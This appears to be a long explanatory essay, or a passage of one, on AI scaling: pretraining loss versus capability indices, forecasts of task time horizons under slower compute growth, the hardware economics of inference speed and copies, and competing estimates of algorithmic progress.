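Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to limits based on loss is that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. To show how much loss leaves out, he compared it with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's performance on that benchmark. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. As with Elo ratings in chess, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success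 on a given benchmark by the same factor.

Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, warns that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. But the two versions agree closely for the models in Kaplan's argument.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
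| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are about 20 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a lower loss, but it scored about ten points lower. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan adds that developers could easily make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how they end pretraining.

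Loss still matters a great deal. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. When he held the loss of the underlying model constant, scores on the index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the recent progress in these models came with lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure the same split applies to the leading closed models.

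Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. From then until November 2025, it rose from about 127 to 154, or 16 to 17 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase has brought 16 to 17 points. This matches the pattern in Ord's argument, in which steady gains require exponentially growing input.

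Each company's rate of improvement may have sped up only once. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the rate roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and was fairly steady before and after. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both increases, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, the index gives little reason to expect the rate to keep doubling.

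The index also didn't speed up in 2026 as sharply as OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which affects their benchmark scores but not their loss. METR presents this as a less thoroughly reviewed research note.

### How slower compute growth would delay longer tasks

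METR measures ability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human professionals take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

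In their model, the time horizon depends only on the effective compute used for training. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments also take compute. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here A is the gain from better algorithms, X is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to X^λ/A^β. If X grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of X. Any change in the growth of compute therefore affects progress through both the size of training runs and the pace of new algorithms.

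Since both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady exponential rates, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the time horizon must be a power of effective compute. Its growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to correct for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test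 as decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 under the old trend. They would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

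OpenAI's total research compute, including experiments, grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. The model can therefore be applied to other growth rates from the chip and power forecasts.

| Growth of research compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (2018 to 2025 trend) | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold a year (growth of new chip supply) | 9 months |
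| 1.49-fold a year (cheaper chips, constant spending) | 21 months |

Even with constant spending, the time horizon would grow about eightfold in just over five years.

On the historical trend, research compute and task length grew at the same rate, so 91 times as much compute went with tasks about 91 times as long, from an hour to more than two working weeks. In the 2022 formula, using 91 times as much compute for a single training run halves the removable loss. Whether the returns look poor, as in Ord's paradox, therefore depends heavily on whether they are measured by loss or by task length. But the longer tasks also reflect better algorithms and training methods developed over the same period, so a company couldn't expect the same gain from spending 91 times as much on a larger version of an old model.

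The forecast's most important assumption is that compute, rather than researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a rapid takeoff driven by software alone. When human or AI researchers are added as a second input, the forecast stays about the same if the supply of research labour slows along with compute. The delays would be shorter if automated researchers kept multiplying while chip growth slowed. The slowdown could also come later than 2028, since the largest training runs can probably keep growing faster than the chip supply until 2029 or 2030.

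### Extrapolating beyond the data

Scaling laws fitted to small models have predicted the loss of much larger ones well when the training method stayed the same. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether a planned training run is worth its price.

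The fitted constants are less reliable for the largest training runs. According to the refit, no model can achieve a loss below 1.82, but the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.80 for a 10^26 FLOP run. Both fits are based on the same few hundred models, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Small errors in measuring those models become large errors in E, so the formula is a poor way to estimate how close present models are to perfect prediction.

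Kaplan and colleagues knew in 2020 that their curves couldn't continue forever. At around 10^24 FLOP, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss that their data formula allowed, so at least one of the two predictions had to be wrong beyond that point. They suggested that models might by then have learned nearly everything they could from text. Training runs have since used more than a hundred times as much compute, and models are still improving, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

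A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a test in which models had to judge whether a bet was wise without being misled by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve.

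Pachocki nevertheless expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would enter that range by about February 2027 if the 2026 rate continues, or in the spring of 2028 at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

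## What can computing power buy after training?

Once training is done, a developer can use its chips to run a larger model, let a model think for longer, run it faster, or run more copies of it. The chips can do a limited amount of computation per second, so doing more of one leaves less for the others.

Colossus 2, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100-equivalent runs at 10% of its peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, the site performs 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the site could generate 750 million tokens a second, more than thirty times the traffic on OpenRouter. It could run 75 million copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each, about three times the speed of ordinary speech.

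Suppose a typical task takes 10,000 tokens. If only arithmetic mattered, the developer would have these choices:

| Use of the site | Copies running | Time per task | Tasks finished per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 75 million | 17 minutes | 75,000 |
| A model ten times larger | 7.5 million | 17 minutes | 7,500 |
| Ten times as much thinking per task | 75 million | 2.8 hours | 7,500 |
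| Ten times the speed | 7.5 million | 1.7 minutes | 75,000 |

### Why speed and number don't trade freely

In the table, one copy at 100 tokens a second takes the same hardware as ten copies at 10. On real chips, the single fast copy would need more hardware, because all the copies on a chip share each reading of the model's parameters from memory. A formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) implies that an H100 must serve about 300 copies at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. An H100 running a single copy leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

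Copies can share the parameters but not their working memory. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Each copy has its own cache, which the chip reads again for every new token. In long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the parameters do, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *TileLens* (2026) notes that each additional user adds another cache, so memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve.

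A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If the model's 100 billion parameters take one byte each, 540 gigabytes remain for caches. Running 75 million copies on the site's 187,500 machines would put 400 copies on each machine, with 1.35 gigabytes of cache per copy. The cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 330 kilobytes per token, so each copy could keep track of only about 4,100 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, which would allow about 19,000 tokens. A copy working on a large software project may need 100,000 tokens, and if every copy needed that many, the site could run only 3 to 14 million copies.

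The rate at which chips read memory also limits speed. Eight H100s can read at most 26.4 terabytes a second. At 100 tokens a second, they can read 264 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second available for each token. Reading the parameters uses 100 gigabytes of that, which leaves 164 gigabytes for the caches of about 121 copies. The table repeats this calculation for other speeds, using Erdil's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100.

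| Tokens per second for each copy | Copies on eight H100s | Total tokens per second | Rent per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 400 | 16,400 | $0.04 |
| 100 | 121 | 12,100 | $0.13 |
| 200 | 24 | 4,800 | $0.67 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | $4.00 |

Running a copy six times faster therefore takes a hundred times as much hardware. Slowing the copies below 41 tokens a second doesn't let the hardware run more of them, because their caches already fill the memory.

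These figures assume perfect hardware. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak reading speed when small models wrote for a single user. That is one reason to assume 10% utilisation for the whole site.

Spreading a copy over more chips lets them read the parameters faster, but the chips must then combine their results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token takes about 320 exchanges. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds with standard software, which limits the model to about 460 tokens a second, however many chips it runs on. In Erdil's full model, the maximum is 152 tokens a second on H100s and 105 on V100s, which are two generations older. Newer chips have increased the number of copies that can run far more than the speed of each copy.

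One way round this is to have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token. Another is to improve the memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, propose stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of today's fast memory. Flash wears out when a computer writes to it often, so it could hold the parameters but not the caches. In the example above, that would free only 100 of the 640 gigabytes, though a much larger model would benefit more.

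AI companies already sell speed separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same increase. Anthropic charged six times the normal price per token when it introduced the option in February 2026 (Willison, 2026), but the price has since fallen to twice the normal rate, according to the user guide claudefa.st. At that price, a fast copy costs five times as much per hour, because it also writes 2.5 times as many tokens. This is close to the result of the memory calculation, where going from 50 to 125 tokens a second makes each copy about four times as expensive. Fifty tokens a second is a realistic starting point, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

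### What longer thinking buys

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers teach them to do this with reinforcement learning, which also makes the models somewhat better at answering briefly. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate this gain from the gain due to longer thinking. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and checked how far the older model fell below that line. He credited this gap to the training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

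| Test | Gain from training, in percentage points | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad practice) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens added about 19 points to the score. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question. If the site in the example used 30 times as many tokens per answer, it could answer only a thirtieth as many questions.

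The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, both now old. Ord (2025) later argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that further reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models use longer chains of thought. His main evidence was a chart that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. A hundred times as much thinking raised o1's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in thinking would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

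Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. It also argues that the extra cost is temporary, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The price per token had risen, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months. At a five- to tenfold annual decline, a 30-fold premium would disappear in about two years or less. Today's abilities would then be cheaper, but anyone who wanted the best available answer would still have to pay for the longest useful thinking.

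Long tasks also need more tokens because they contain more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If a week's work costs 40 times as much as an hour's work for an AI, it is no worse value. Ord suspects that the ratio of AI cost to human cost is getting worse, and writes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the dollar cost of AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of their tasks. Redwood's measure is the right one for deciding whether AI labour will stay cheap, but Ord's token counts matter more for estimating how many chips it will need.

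*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that extra thinking stops improving performance past a certain number of tokens, which depends on the model and the task. The hacking exercise that no model could complete with fewer than 30 million tokens shows that some recent models can make productive use of very large token budgets.

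Long thinking also takes time. Claude used 14 million tokens to find its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would take more than three days to write that many. A thousand copies could do it in under five minutes, but only if they didn't need to read one another's work.

### When more copies help

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memories, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. For instance, a company could train one copy as a specialist, then run thousands of copies of it while there is work for them. Identical copies can also share what they learn by averaging the corrections that each would make to its parameters.

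But shared records can mislead. Suppose one copy advises doctors and recommends a drug mainly for the sickest patients, many of whom die. Another copy that sees only the treatments and the deaths might conclude the drug is dangerous. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn their effects.

Copies are most useful when they can work independently and something can check the results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues tested a model on real software problems, giving it up to 250 attempts at each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt, and for 56% at least one of the 250 attempts was correct. Automatic tests could pick out the correct attempts. On problems without such tests, choosing the most common answer stopped improving accuracy after a few hundred attempts.

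Teams of agents that have to cooperate give more mixed results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Coordination used tokens that a single agent could have spent on reasoning.

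Sometimes people can reorganise a task so that copies of a model can share it. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. When they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an existing compiler handle most of the files and left each copy a different random selection of files, so that they found different bugs.

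Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up a job. If a fraction s of the job must happen in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, the job goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as it would with one copy. Suppose a job takes one copy 1,000 hours, 100 of which must happen in sequence. A thousand copies finish it in about 101 hours, and 75 million copies still need 100. If the thousand copies also run 2.5 times as fast, they need only about 40. So once a company has enough copies, paying a high price for faster ones can make sense.

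Some calculations have to be done almost entirely in sequence. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram argues that for many systems the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow the rules one step at a time. Minds cope by finding features they can predict without simulating every detail. Wolfram suggests that a larger brain could keep more of these shortcuts in mind at once and use many more concepts than the roughly 30,000 common words of a human language. This is speculation, but it could explain why a larger model may sometimes succeed where many copies of a smaller one fail.

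### How far apart the parts of a mind can be

The speed of light would constrain the largest minds. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculated that a similar digital mind could extend over 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. The limit would fall to 30 kilometres at a thousand times human speed and to 30 metres at a million times.

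Present language models can tolerate much less distance between chips. At 50 tokens a second, with 320 exchanges per token, the chips running one copy have about 62 microseconds for each exchange. Light in an optical fibre travels about 12 kilometres in that time. Developers can train a model at sites thousands of kilometres apart, because training needs far fewer exchanges per second, but the chips running each copy have to be in one place.

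*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that if every part of a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres had to stay synchronised, it could take only 25 steps a second. Many fast, local subsystems could avoid this limit by working mostly on their own and communicating at a slower pace. Sandberg thinks human brains already do something similar, since fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement while slower ones step in when needed. With enough levels, he suggests, a very large mind might still experience itself as a single mind, though it would have to make most of its decisions locally.

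Wiring is another obstacle. In a sphere, the number of processors can grow with the cube of the radius, and the average length of a long-distance connection grows with the radius. Doubling the radius therefore allows eight times as many processors but requires sixteen times the volume of long-distance wiring. Sandberg's example, a diamond-like sphere called Zeus with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, has a layer of processors and memory only 1,350 metres thick, and connections fill the interior. If the processors switch once every trillionth of a second, they take about 60 billion steps while a signal crosses the sphere.

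Slower computers can also be larger, because they produce less heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a computer that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. If it uses nearly reversible circuits, running them at 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold. The computer can then be a thousand times wider and do about 30 million times as much computation in total. A computer designed to do the most thinking would therefore be much larger and slower than one designed to think fastest.

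### Fast copying and scarce hardware

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied standard economics to a world of "ems", or emulated human brains. He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Extra speed costs much more for language models, and the memory calculation suggests why. Copies of a language model save money by sharing one reading of the parameters. They lose that saving at higher speeds, when fewer copies fit on each machine. Each em has its own memories and soon differs from every other em, so ems would not have this saving at any speed.

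Speed would still have limits at both ends. Ems a thousand times faster than humans would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delays. At the slow end, AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em needs as much memory at half speed as at full speed, so slowing down saves little once memory is the main cost. Hanson expects managers to run fast, because one fast mind can coordinate more tasks. Short-lived copies, each made for a single task and then ended or retired, would do most of the work.

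Copying a trained model is fast. An H100's network connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, so one machine could send a 100-gigabyte model to another in two seconds. If every machine that had the model kept passing it on, all 187,500 machines at the site would have it after 18 rounds, or 36 seconds. Running more copies after that would require more chips or less computation per copy, and the computing power of newly sold chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

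*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that if people keep making digital minds and hardware for as long as it is profitable, the number of minds could grow explosively until it reached other limits, and competition would push their wages down towards the cost of keeping them running. Hanson similarly expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. In the memory example, a copy running at 41 tokens a second costs four cents an hour, which is too low a wage for any human to live on.

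Scarce chips could delay this outcome. In February 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.6, or $4.50 an hour for a copy writing continuously at 50 tokens a second. Part of the difference from four cents covers development costs and profit, and the model may also be larger. But while customers want more copies than the available chips can run, the price can stay well above the running cost, and the difference goes to whoever owns the chips and the models. Shulman and Bostrom's prediction holds only if the supply of chips catches up with demand and governments don't limit how many copies people may make.

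They are also concerned with the minds themselves, if some turn out to be conscious. An owner could delete an old mind and at once replace it with a newer one that earns more on the same hardware, so many minds might have very short lives. They argue that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a strong moral case for giving scarce energy to the digital minds.

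## How far can better algorithms replace hardware, energy and data?

Better algorithms let a developer do the same work with fewer chips and less electricity, and sometimes with less data. By 2019, programmers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with 1/44 of its training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) say a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f if it needs C/f FLOP to reach the same performance that an old method reaches with C FLOP.

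This definition leaves open what counts as the same performance and which old method to compare with. Estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, mostly because researchers made these choices differently.

### From three times a year to sixty

The lowest of these figures comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of error in predicting text halved about every eight months, a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The newest methods usually went into the largest models, so the methods' effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the total by a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues' study also leaves out everything that happens after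 pretraining, which is a serious gap for recent models. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's loss curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress with benchmark scores, which reflect post-training. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, then estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models trained with the same methods within three families of Meta's Llama. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The best models had gained another 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Achieving that additional gain through compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

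The 0.168 figure is the weak point of this estimate. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, because its larger models improved less with extra compute and so more of the gain is attributed to algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times. A model's benchmark scores also rise when it thinks for longer, so part of the sixfold gain is a saving in training compute that is offset by more compute when the model is used.

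*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute that later models need to match earlier ones is falling. For each level of capability, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, while an average with subjective weights gave a factor of 60. MIRI expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

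These catch-up figures could be too high. Small models often learn from text that larger models wrote, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger ones. Ho and colleagues excluded such "distilled" models for this reason. Developers also increasingly train on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The figures are useful for guessing how soon a company with few chips could copy today's best model, but they are a poor guide to how fast the best model will improve.

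| Yearly gain | Performance held fixed | Time for the required compute to halve | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Error in predicting text | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | Combined benchmark score, best models | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | Benchmark score, cheapest models (median) | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | Benchmark score, cheapest models (weighted) | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

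Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that even the lowest figure overstates how much learning methods have improved. He credits them with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He says he has no experience training language models, but he tests his view on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes guesses that this drop could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 from better training text.

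If that split is roughly right, the largest saving came from data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on selected educational pages. So a developer can save compute by training on better text, but only if that text exists or somebody pays to produce it.

Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication delays cut the share of chip capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They could report this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice.

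Forecasts of effective compute depend on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. Genewein and colleagues estimate roughly tenfold growth a year by multiplying a factor of 3.75 for hardware and spending by a factor of 3 for algorithms. Using Byrnes's 30% for algorithms instead would give about fivefold growth, and using the sixfold figure would give about 22-fold.

### Do the gains need large models?

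Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better tokens and sparse models brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

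Model size explains much of the rest. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the scale of 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Together, these changes give a factor of about 3,360, which is within a factor of seven of the 2024 estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on model size,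 account for 88% of the combined gain.

Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency can depend on which algorithm is the baseline. If a company switches to sparse Transformers and then discovers nothing further, but trains with more compute every year, its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The study extrapolates a long way from its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million parameters. Nobody has spent years learning how to train very large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and didn't test different training data. But if its findings are broadly right, the developers with the fewest chips have gained the least from better algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law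 brings in a decade.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. His team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters, and those that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Other methods show little benefit until models are large. One is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process and generate text. It looked unimportant when it appeared in 2019 because researchers tried it mostly on small models that had memory to spare.

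His test case is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 does at least as well on most benchmarks. The ratio is similar in FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for Llama.

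DeepSeek-V3 shows that better algorithms can make up for a roughly tenfold shortage of chips, though it doesn't show that they can make up for a thousandfold one. Josephson points out that the methods that helped most work best in large models, and DeepSeek-V3's training run still took over a thousand times as much compute as GPT-2's. The published GPU hours also leave out the experiments that came before the final run.

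In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that some algorithmic gains depend on scale but thinks this has little effect on companies' own estimates, because they probably compare each model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the 2026 methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company tests the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the gain with compute held fixed is a factor of 2.5.

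Davidson's reply works for yearly comparisons if real numbers resemble his, which only the companies have the data to check. Gundlach and colleagues' result covers a decade in which compute grew by a factor of millions. If a company's chip supply stopped growing, it would probably keep finding improvements, though somewhat more slowly, but it could miss the rare large ones. Researchers would mistake a method for a failure if it only helped at a scale too large for anyone to test.

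### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

In the article of 4 December 2026 that contained Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some of these were the best available when they came out. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and said that publishing the figure was a competitive disadvantage.

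Outsiders had good reason to make high estimates of training compute, because the largest known runs had been growing fivefold a year. Vladimir Nesov, for example, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he halved his estimate of the hardware they had needed and now assumes that the chips ran at higher precision, which halves their speed. Anthropic had corrected a similar overestimate before. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who said the company had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company said at the time that future models would be much bigger.

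The word "most" in the disclosure means that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, and Anthropic published no figures for individual models. According to the same discussion, the total includes reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether the compute for larger models that helped train smaller ones is also counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when European lawmakers drafted their AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation and on text written by models, and the usual ways of counting often miss the compute for both.

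METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR's researchers found most informative, so readers can't check most of the evidence.

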